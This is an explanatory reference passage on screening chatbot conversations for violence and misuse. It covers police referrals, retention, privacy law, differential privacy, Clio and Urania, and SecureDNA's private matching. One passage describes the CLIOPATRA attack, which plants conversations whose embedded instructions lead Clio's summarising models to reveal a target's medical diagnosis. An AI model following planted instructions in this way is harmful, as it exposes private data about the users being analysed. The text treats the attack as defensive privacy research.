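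The results depend heavily on how many planners there are. With 1,000 planners instead of 100, the original thresholds would produce 810 correct reports and about 1,000 mistaken ones, which looks much more acceptable. The example also assumes that every planner reveals something about their plans to the chatbot, and those who don't will escape at any threshold.

Real users don't divide neatly into planners and harmless people either. Someone may mean a threat when typing it and drop the idea by morning, or may need a doctor more than a police officer. OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter could be much more accurate than the ones in this example, or less accurate, and the total alone doesn't show which.

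How many mistaken reports are acceptable depends on how the police respond to them. A thousand careful phone calls might be justified if they prevented several murders, but a thousand armed raids could also kill people. Companies can't control the police response, but they can state how confident they are, describe any sign of mental illness, and say plainly if they have no evidence of a weapon. They should also consider that someone else may have typed the threat, since a person with access to another user's account could use it to get that user arrested.

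### How long conversations last, and who else can get them

A provider has to keep conversations for some time so that its reviewers can notice patterns, hear appeals and recognise banned users who return. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. Under its rules at that time, however, Anthropic could keep flagged chats for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. It could therefore still hold a score after erasing the chat that might show the score was wrong. Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026, as Constantin notes, so the periods may have changed.

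Stored conversations can leak. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories open to anyone on the internet. A leaked list of users flagged for violence would be more damaging, because readers might assume that everyone on it was dangerous, even though more than 99.9% of the people flagged in the example above would be harmless.

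Courts can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The case did not concern violence, and the users whose chats OpenAI preserved were not involved in it.

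Parties to other private lawsuits can also ask for chats. OpenAI has a procedure for civil subpoenas and says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026).

Governments are asking for more data too. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving US authorities the content of conversations, except in an emergency where there is a danger of death or serious injury. A subpoena can be enough for other account information. If an agency asks OpenAI to preserve a user's data, the company will keep it for 90 days and can extend this by another 90. It normally tells the user about a demand before complying, unless telling them would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive.

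OpenAI's reports show how quickly these requests have grown:

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for other data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. Some of the increase must come from growth in ChatGPT's use, and police forces have also learned that chat logs can be evidence. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. A year earlier, it had disclosed data for 10 of 13 content requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025: two for content, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data.

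OpenAI's referrals now seem to produce more cases than warrants do. The company made more than 200 referrals in three months, compared with 146 government requests for content in the preceding six. A judge normally has to approve a warrant before the police can read someone's chats, but no judge examines a referral before the company sends it. The company's internal review is therefore the main protection for most users it reports, which is a reason for an outside body to check a sample of those decisions.

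Companies also find new uses for old conversations, which may include training new models. OpenAI has recently begun to use "safety summaries", notes about earlier conversations that help ChatGPT recognise danger in later ones. In OpenAI's tests on one of its models, safe responses in cases involving harm to others improved by 52%. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

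These summaries could help reveal a slow build-up that a single message doesn't show. But with an accuracy score of 4.34, they may contain mistakes, and a short note that someone has talked about hurting a relative is easier to misread than a long conversation. A later government of the kind Bostrom feared would also inherit a summary of users' worst moments.

A provider could reduce most of these dangers by deleting a flag, along with the text and the classifier's score, soon after a reviewer clears it. It would need to keep records of bans and referrals for longer so that users can appeal and outsiders can check its decisions. Reviewers might miss some people whose pattern of use becomes clear only over a year, but the provider would no longer hold a permanent list made up almost entirely of harmless users.

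### The Canadian privacy investigation

Canada's privacy regulators criticised OpenAI in May 2026, three months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but for different reasons. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, a Canadian Press story, reports the results of a joint investigation that the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec began in 2023.

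The regulators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information when training its models, including details about people's health, political views and children. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* reports that the company had not obtained consent. People also had no easy way to see, correct or delete the information it held about them.

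OpenAI has retired the models it trained in this way, and now uses a filter to find and mask names, phone numbers and similar details in its training data. It agreed to add a notice within three months to the version of ChatGPT that people can use without an account. The notice tells them that OpenAI may use their chats for training and that they shouldn't share sensitive information. OpenAI also agreed to make other changes within six months, such as making it easier for users to understand the data they export. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

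The investigation is relevant to monitoring because people can't sensibly choose what to tell a chatbot unless they know who may read it and what the company may do with it later. The findings don't establish that OpenAI broke the law by screening conversations for violence or by failing to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Dufresne called the duty to warn the authorities "a separate issue".

### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

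People who know that someone may read their conversations can become more cautious, even about harmless subjects. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decide not to ask.

Some of the best-known evidence predates chatbots. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Views of those articles fell by roughly 20% to 30%. Reading them was legal, and almost all their readers must have been harmless.

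The study can't show how much company monitoring changes the way people use chatbots. Other events may have affected the traffic, and a government spying in secret may frighten people more than a company that announces its rules. But chatbot users may have more to hide, since they describe their own lives as well as looking things up.

Many users seem not to have known about the monitoring. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed its police referrals midway through a long post about mental health. Angry comments don't show how many people changed their behaviour. The Florida woman's remark about a diary suggests that at least one user still thought of her chats as private a year later.

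Without reading anyone's messages, a provider could use aggregate statistics to measure whether people ask fewer questions about subjects such as depression or extremism after a widely reported arrest. A fall wouldn't always be bad, because some of the missing questions might have come from people planning harm. But a fall in requests for help would be worrying, especially among people with violent thoughts whom a calm reply might have steered towards a doctor or a friend.

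Monitoring may also push dangerous users elsewhere. Anyone who reads about an arrest can switch to a provider with weaker checks, or run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. Careful planners are the most likely to switch, so the people who stay on a monitored service may be those who are impulsive, distressed or unaware of the monitoring. Some of them are still dangerous. The man who named his former girlfriend and set a deadline, for example, typed his plan into one of the world's best-known chatbots.

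### Whether reporting should be compulsory

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes if OpenAI didn't do so quickly. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would weigh OpenAI's information about the shooting before acting. In May, Dufresne thought Parliament might well consider what organisations must report.

One argument for a duty to report is that victims have no say in how a company sets its reporting threshold. A provider may be the only organisation that knows about a plan. If its employees read a credible threat to kill someone and keep quiet, the intended victim can't hide and the police can't help. Solomon argued that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." A law could also set the same standard for every company, so a user's chance of being stopped wouldn't depend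 on which chatbot they chose.

Supporters can add that companies already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, so a duty to report the most serious cases needn't involve any new surveillance. It would only determine what companies do with information their staff have already read.

Civil libertarians reply that a legal duty would change how much companies look for and how readily they report it. Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference with chatbots. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questioned how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state. A government that can require companies to report planned shootings could later require them to report protests or illegal immigration, using the same software.

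Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, argued that police don't have the expertise to evaluate much of what such systems would send them, including messages from people in a mental health crisis. He also warned that laws written in response to a horrific crime may fail to prevent the next one while creating new harms. OpenAI similarly said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

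The safety argument for reporting users is most convincing for specific, imminent threats, where reviewers can be fairly sure the danger is real and the police know whom to protect. The civil-liberties argument becomes stronger as the threshold for reporting falls, because many more harmless people are reported for each additional person who is planning harm.

A narrow duty to report imminent and credible threats would reflect this difference. But OpenAI's reviewers already applied roughly that test in June 2025 and decided the Tumbler Ridge account didn't meet it. A law certain to cover that account would have to include vaguer signs of danger, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users showed similar signs and never hurt anyone. The company could count them by applying its newer criteria to the accounts it banned in 2025. Parliament should have that number before it chooses a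 threshold.

Companies already have reasons to report too much. Lawyers for families in Tumbler Ridge expect to seek US$1 billion from OpenAI, according to a Narcity headline, while a harmless user visited by police may never learn which message led to the visit. A fine for failing to report would add to this imbalance. A law could offset it by requiring companies to tell users about a referral once it is safe, and by giving users a way to correct the record.

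Geist would start with greater transparency about companies' standards and turn to legislation if companies refuse. Publishing the general criteria, the number of flags and referrals, and the share that proved groundless would help both sides without revealing anything about individual users. But it could give a would-be attacker some idea of what to avoid saying, so companies would have reason to show the exact phrases and scores that trigger a flag only to an outside reviewer.

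## Counting misuse in aggregate with differential privacy

Many questions about misuse don't concern any particular user. A regulator may want to know whether requests for malware doubled after a new model came out, and a company may want to know what kinds of harmless chats its filters keep flagging. Software can answer such questions by processing the conversations and reporting only totals, so no employee has to read them. But totals can expose individuals, and an overseer who wants a guarantee against this has to accept some error in the numbers.

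### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in how people use its model Claude. It takes a sample of conversations through five steps:

1. **Extract features.** A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
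2. **Cluster.** Software converts each short description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups descriptions whose numbers are similar.
3. **Drop small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads some of the descriptions in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
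5. **Check for private details.** Another model scores each summary for privacy, and Clio removes any that could identify a person or a small group.

The analyst sees only the summaries and counts, which Clio arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about 18 harmful subjects, the kind that matter most for counting misuse, its accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlap between the categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

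Tamkin and colleagues tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations. An automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the final summaries. The checker was a prompted model that had scored 98% on 1,237 test examples, but if one model doesn't recognise a detail as private, another may not either. The researchers acknowledge that failures at different steps could be linked in this way.

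### What Anthropic learns from it

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops some of the privacy steps. It keeps small clusters, skips the final check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. In one run, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also found that the company's filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a CV or the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Fixing mistakes like these means reviewers read fewer chats from harmless people.

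Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote the questions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own data and gave the teams only the summaries and totals. It passed on most findings about misuse, but altered or removed clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. This affected fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones and why.

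The totals are rough. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the system tends to describe conversations as worse than they are, partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a problem even where there was none. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead, with an option for "nothing notable". A regulator who wants to track misuse over time should insist on such categories, because otherwise rewording a question could be enough to produce a rise.

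### How planted conversations can expose someone

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's so that Clio groups them with the target's. The planted conversations also contain instructions that make Clio's models put the diagnosis in the published summary.

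In a sample of about 1,000 chats, the attacker extracted the diagnoses of roughly 65% of targets when Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open models, and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, the figure was 17%. With 100,000 chats it fell to 2%, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues also gave the final privacy check 163 summaries from which the attacker had read a diagnosis, and it rejected none.

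Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and the planted conversations would still have to be picked in the random sample and get past human review. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks with the pilot's results and could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't rule out their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's details in advance.

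The risk to any one Claude user currently looks small, mainly because of the sampling. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, the target's conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample, however many others the attacker plants. But this protection would mostly disappear if an overseer asked for a summary of every flagged conversation in one small country.

### The guarantee

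Even correct totals with no names can reveal private information about someone. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The last user must have shown high frustration, although the system had hidden that category for being too small. Comparing two reports can also reveal private information. If one report shows that 41 of a firm's employees asked a chatbot about depression, and an updated version that leaves out one person shows 40, a colleague who knows which person was left out learns that this person asked about depression.

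Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to a result before anyone publishes it. The published result would then be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Formally, a procedure M satisfies the guarantee if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and for every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, including a person can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely, so an observer learns very little about whether that person was there. At ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000 times, which promises almost nothing. Many systems add a tiny extra term, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows the guarantee to fail very rarely.

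The simplest way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the company adds a random number x drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε:

p(x) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls equally on both sides. Adding one person to the data shifts the curve by one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 14 people at ε = 0.1.

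### What the noise does to small groups

The noise is the same size whether the company is counting 50 people or 10,000, so it distorts small groups far more. If the size of the group is public, the typical error in a published percentage is:

| People in the group | Error at ε = 1 | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 points | 28 points |
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.014 points | 0.14 points |

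If 20 of 50 users in a group (40%) asked about a banned subject, the published rate at ε = 0.1 could easily be 12% or 68%. If 4,000 of 10,000 users asked, the published rate would probably be between 39.8% and 40.2%.

In the loan example near the start of this reference, the bank had 1,000 applicants from one group and 400 from the other, and a demographic parity gap of 15 points. At ε = 0.1, the noise would typically shift the measured gap by about 4 points, so an auditor would still see it.

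Misuse is harder to count because it is rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations and reports that about 0.002% broke its election rules. That is about five conversations if the percentage applies to the whole sample. With noise at ε = 1, the published count would fall between 2 and 8 about 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, that range would widen to between −25 and 35.

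A count of five is uncertain even without noise, since another random sample might easily have contained two violations or ten. At ε = 1, the noise adds less error than the sampling does, and a larger sample makes both errors smaller relative to the count. A sample of 25 million conversations would contain about 500 violations, and even at ε = 0.1 the noise would typically change that count by only 3%. A company that wants to publish a private count of something rare should therefore run its classifier on as much traffic as it can.

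### How repeated questions use up the budget

Each new answer reveals a little more, and the budgets add up. If a company answers one question at ε = 0.3 and another at ε = 0.7 using the same data, the total is ε = 1.

Repeated reports weaken privacy because the noise averages out. Suppose a company publishes a weekly count of users who ask about explosives, adding fresh noise each time at ε = 0.1. If the true count hardly changes, a reader who averages a year of reports reduces the typical error from 14 people to 2. For someone who used the service every week, the total ε over that year is 5.2, and the limit on how much their presence can change the probability of any set of published results rises from a factor of 1.11 to about 180.

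If each conversation belongs to only one of 20 categories, the company can publish all 20 counts with the privacy budget for one, because removing a conversation changes only one count. If a conversation can count towards all 20, a total budget of 1 leaves 0.05 for each count, and the typical error rises to 28. An overseer should therefore decide which few numbers matter before anyone runs the analysis. Once the budget is used up, the company has to stop answering questions about that data or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

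### Urania and its cost in quality

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does roughly what Clio does, but with differential privacy. The system adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it measures their size, and it drops clusters that appear too small. For each sampled conversation, a model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords.

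The model that writes the summary never sees a conversation, so instructions planted in one can't reach it. Those instructions can at most change the five keywords chosen for that conversation, and the noise is large enough to hide the change. Later processing of the noisy keywords can't weaken the privacy guarantee. Clio's protection, by contrast, depends on models following instructions to leave out private details.

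Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania. When this version ran on Claude models at ε = 25, 48% of the diagnoses the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, 65% were correct. Privacy budgets this large give only very weak formal guarantees, so even weak noise seems to help in practice. Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the three researchers who tested the attack, also worked on Urania.

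The quality of Urania's results fell sharply as the privacy guarantee became stronger. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those that a simplified copy of Clio found in the same public conversations. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, Urania scored 0.72 at its weakest privacy setting and 0.08 at its strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The budgets for each step add up to an ε of about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest, so Urania lost most of the topics before it reached a budget that most specialists would call strict.

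Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. Small topics are the most likely to be lost, and a new kind of misuse usually starts small. Noise can also make an empty cluster look large enough to keep. Urania then fills it with random keywords and reports a topic that nobody discussed. Model judges comparing the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is only weak evidence that Urania's summaries are good, since a model that scored the summaries separately gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5.

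The guarantee also covers only one conversation, but most people have many. Someone with 20 conversations in the data gets a guarantee 20 times weaker, so a total privacy budget of 5 becomes 100. Companies can fix this by using only one conversation from each user, though this makes the sample smaller.

### Later systems

Google has since used Urania on real traffic with a much smaller privacy budget. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. They report a total budget of at most 0.04 for all their statistics, and no researcher looked at an image or a prompt. With simple Laplace noise, a single count that used this whole budget would typically be off by about 35 conversations. An error that size hardly matters for a cluster of several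 thousand, but it would badly distort the count for a cluster of 50, the smallest size they kept. They were studying popular uses such as advertising and teaching, which suit the method much better than rare abuse does.

Another Google system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), starts with an analyst's questions and uses a model to work out which features of a conversation would answer them. SHIP sorts every conversation into categories for each feature, then publishes an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real one. Analysts can query the published table as often as they like without using any more of the privacy budget.

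At ε = 1, 63% of questions about WildChat were answered correctly using SHIP's table, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries. Chen and colleagues note that they designed SHIP for this task and Urania for open-ended exploration, and that their scoring may favour SHIP. The comparison still suggests that an overseer who knows what to ask will learn much more from the same privacy budget. Looking for a kind of misuse nobody has thought of requires something closer to Clio or Urania.

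SHIP did badly on long conversations that moved through several topics, and its table made them look shorter than they were. This matters for safety because some users reach a dangerous request through a series of harmless ones.

### How fairness audits handle small groups

Fairness auditors face the same difficulty with small groups, which are often the most exposed to discrimination. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) recommended that advertising platforms give auditors differentially private data. Outside auditors often had to use the same tools as ordinary advertisers, which was slow and expensive. Platforms also altered their figures with improvised privacy techniques, whose effect on the results is hard to calculate. An auditor who knows how much noise a platform has added can allow for it.

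Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann turned this into a detailed proposal in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023). The auditor gives the platform an advertisement and a list of people whose race or sex the auditor already knows. The platform's software scores how relevant the advertisement is to each person, and the platform returns only a noisy summary of the scores for each group. The auditor then checks whether the groups differ.

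For one measure of fairness, they calculated that an audit with the noise typically needs about four times as many people as one without it, and at most 6.34 times as many. An audit that would have needed 1,000 people from a group would typically need about 4,000. A platform with a billion users can easily supply that many for large groups, but a small minority in one town may not have 4,000 members.

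Meta's work went further because a legal settlement required results. In 2021 the company announced a way to study race on its services without storing each user's race. It planned to survey users and split their answers among outside institutions with secure multiparty computation, so that only group totals would emerge. In 2022 it settled a US Justice Department case alleging that it discriminated in how it delivered housing advertisements. It then built a system that compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery if the two groups differ too much.

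For this system, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes and adds differentially private noise to the totals. The settlement's targets for the end of 2023 were that the two audiences should differ by no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements when compared by sex, and for 81% when compared by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance, but Meta kept the raw data. The system measures an advertisement only after enough people have seen it, so it can't correct one with a very small audience. Estimating race this way is also less accurate for some small groups, such as Native Americans, and that error would remain even without the added noise.

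Airbnb uses a different protection, k-anonymity, in Project Lighthouse, which began in 2020 and measures whether guests of different perceived races have the same chance of booking a home. An outside contractor judges each guest's perceived race from a first name and profile photo, while Airbnb holds the booking records. Before anyone combines the two, Airbnb alters the records so that they fall into groups of at least k records that match on the details that could identify a guest. Latanya Sweeney, who introduced k-anonymity, reviewed *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022).

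Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black succeeded in about 91% of their attempts to book in 2021, compared with about 94% for guests perceived as white. It protected the data with k-anonymity, which adds no noise but blurs or drops records that too few others match, so it also loses the most detail in small groups. The company ran simulations to check that it could still measure a gap between groups, and *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (2025) describes how it sets minimum standards for the remaining data. Under differential privacy, a three-point gap would also be clear among 10,000 guests, but among 50 guests the noise at ε = 1 would be about as large as the gap.

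K-anonymity offers weaker protection than differential privacy because it doesn't limit what someone can learn by combining a release with other information. Liu and colleagues describe Clio's safeguards as loosely based on k-anonymity. An attacker can exploit that weakness by planting conversations that make up the rest of a group.

### Why a private count can't find one dangerous user

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect a result, including a dangerous person. Suppose a company designs a differentially private alarm to go off when someone is planning an attack, and without that person's data it would go off by mistake 1% of the time. At ε = 1, adding the data can make the alarm at most 2.7 times as likely, so it would catch the planner at most 2.7% of the time, and at ε = 0.1 at most 1.1% of the time. No differentially private algorithm can exceed these limits,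 because they follow from the definition.

Clio has a similar limit when its privacy steps are on. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. To find one user, a company has to flag individual conversations, which involves mistakes and intrusions. Private counts are still useful alongside such a system, because an overseer can use them to check whether a type of misuse is growing and whether the filters are flagging the wrong people.

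Differential privacy also protects only what the company publishes. Urania and SHIP use the central version, in which the company collects the real data and adds noise while analysing it. Clio also starts from the real data but adds no noise. Google's and Anthropic's models still read the conversations, and a thief, a court or an employee with access could obtain the stored conversations.

In the local version, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, so the company never receives an answer it can be sure is true. A phone might, for example, answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 73% of the time and falsely the other 27%, which gives ε = 1. The company can correct for the false answers in the total, but the phones' random errors still add up. With 10,000 users, the count would typically be off by 96 people, compared with 1.4 in the central version. An error of that size would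 be tolerable when measuring a common activity, but it would make the count of a rare one useless. The local version also wouldn't keep chats from the company, which has to process them to reply.

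## Checking requests against a secret list without reading them

A private count can show that requests for malware are rising, but it can't identify anyone making them. That requires checking each request against a list of the most dangerous items. A company shouldn't have to show an outside overseer millions of harmless requests, and the overseer may not want to show the company the list, which is itself hazardous. Private matching is a cryptographic way to compare the requests with the list while revealing little more than whether they match. Companies that make DNA to order already use it.

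### How SecureDNA checks an order

A scientist who needs a piece of DNA sends a manufacturer its sequence, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. The manufacturer should refuse to make a dangerous virus, but customers often consider their sequences trade secrets. A Swiss foundation launched SecureDNA, a free screening system, in late 2022. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how SecureDNA checks an order without showing the sequence to anyone except the customer and the manufacturer.

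The steps below use tiny numbers and two key holders. After each calculation, everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. **Cut and hash.** The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long, and uses a hash function to turn each piece into a number. Suppose one piece becomes 3.
2. **Blind.** The software picks a random secret number, say 4, and raises 3 to the 4th power. This gives 81, which leaves a remainder of 12.
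3. **Apply the key.** The software sends 12 to two key holders, whose secret numbers are 2 and 3. One returns 12² (remainder 6) and the other returns 12³ (remainder 3).
4. **Combine and unblind.** The software multiplies 6 by 3 to get 18, then raises 18 to the 3rd power, which leaves 13. This removes the blinding because 4 × 3 = 12, and raising any number in this example to the 12th power gives the same number back.
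5. **Compare.** The software sends 13 to a database of numbers that SecureDNA made in the same way from hazardous sequences. If 13 is there, the piece matches.

If M is the hashed piece, β the blinding number and k the combined key (here 2 + 3 = 5), the calculation is

((M^β)^k)^(1/β) = M^k

The result doesn't depend on β, so the same piece always produces the same final number. But the key holders see only the blinded number, which changes randomly each time, so they learn nothing about the sequence from it. The real system uses numbers far too large to guess.

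The key prevents the kind of guessing that weakens Bricman's hashed tests, because each guess needs the help of the key holders, who can limit how many they answer.

SecureDNA also splits the key into shares, and a minimum number of holders, such as three out of five, must act together to use it. The holders replace their shares regularly, so a thief can't combine a share stolen this month with others stolen next month.

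The manufacturer receives an answer of accept, alert or deny. It also gets a signed, dated statement of how many pieces SecureDNA checked and against which version of the list. A regulator could use these statements to confirm, without seeing any orders, that screening took place. Approved laboratories can buy specific hazardous sequences by attaching a certificate to their order.

### Speed and errors

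The cryptography adds very little delay. The manufacturer's software handles about 1,100 letters of DNA a second on each processor core, and Baum and colleagues report that a typical check finishes faster than most web pages load. They estimated in 2024 that $50,000 of server hardware would be enough to screen all DNA made worldwide over the next five years.

Baum and colleagues also ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter DNA fragments, totalling 67 million letters, that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. It would have refused 0.41% of the genes. Many of these seemed to come from single customers ordering many variants of one gene, so the refusals affected fewer orders than genes. The team counts none of the refusals as random false alarms, because every refused sequence came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. This count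 is generous, because nearly two in five refusals involved relatives of listed viruses, and a scientist working on one of those relatives might well call the refusal a mistake.

An outside test gives a better idea of how often screening misses hazards. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, tested SecureDNA and five other tools for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each tool labelled the same 999 fragments, about half of them hazardous. The tools missed between 0.2% and 4.8% of the hazardous fragments and wrongly flagged between 0% and 3.3% of the harmless ones. The results are anonymous, so readers can't tell which are SecureDNA's. Many of the errors reflected disagreements about what counts as hazardous, such as whether to flag a gene that helps a bacterium cause disease but also does routine work in harmless species.

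NIST has run monthly tests for DNA manufacturers since August 2025, with SecureDNA as one of three partners. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the median manufacturer was catching 96.75% of hazardous fragments as of July 2026, missing about 6 or 7 of the 200 in each test. The pass mark is 95%.

No screening tool can stop an order sent to a manufacturer that doesn't screen. RAND's *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known manufacturers have publicly identifiable screening. Larger manufacturers are more likely to screen. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that members of one voluntary group make about 80% of the world's synthetic DNA.

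### What a customer or a corrupt operator could learn

Private matching hides everything except the answer, so a customer whose order is refused still learns that SecureDNA considers the sequence hazardous. In 2024 every hazard on the list was already public, so refusals revealed little. They would reveal more if scientists added newly discovered threats to the list, as Baum and colleagues hope they will.

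A curious customer could also send many sequences to map the list. They would gain the most from learning which altered versions of a hazard the list includes, because they could then look for one it missed. SecureDNA limits the number of queries, looks for unusual patterns and periodically changes the altered versions on its list.

A corrupt operator's power depends on which part of the system it controls:

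| Who is corrupt | What they could learn or do |
|---|---|
| One key holder | Learn nothing about orders or the list from the key share alone |
| The database operator | See the length of each order and whether customers' orders overlap, leak the hashed list, or give false answers |
| Enough key holders acting together | Rebuild the key and test guesses about both the orders and the list |

Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found a software flaw that prevented the servers from verifying which manufacturer was contacting them. A corrupt server could pose as an honest manufacturer and use that manufacturer's query allowance to explore the list. The underlying cryptography was sound, and the researchers rated the risk as low. SecureDNA adopted their fix, which took about five lines of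 code.

Two weaknesses are harder to fix. The SecureDNA Foundation issues the certificates the whole system depends on and also releases the system's software, so everyone has to trust one organisation. SecureDNA also relies heavily on unpublished monitoring software, which Sherman and colleagues couldn't examine. They point out that good monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

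In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for known child abuse images among photos that users were about to upload to iCloud. Child-protection organisations would supply fingerprints of the known images, made with a perceptual hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture.

The iPhone would compare each photo with a protected copy of the list and attach the encrypted result to the upload. The phone couldn't tell whether a photo had matched, and Apple couldn't read any of the results until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then check the matching images before making a report. Users could avoid the scan by not backing up their photos to iCloud.

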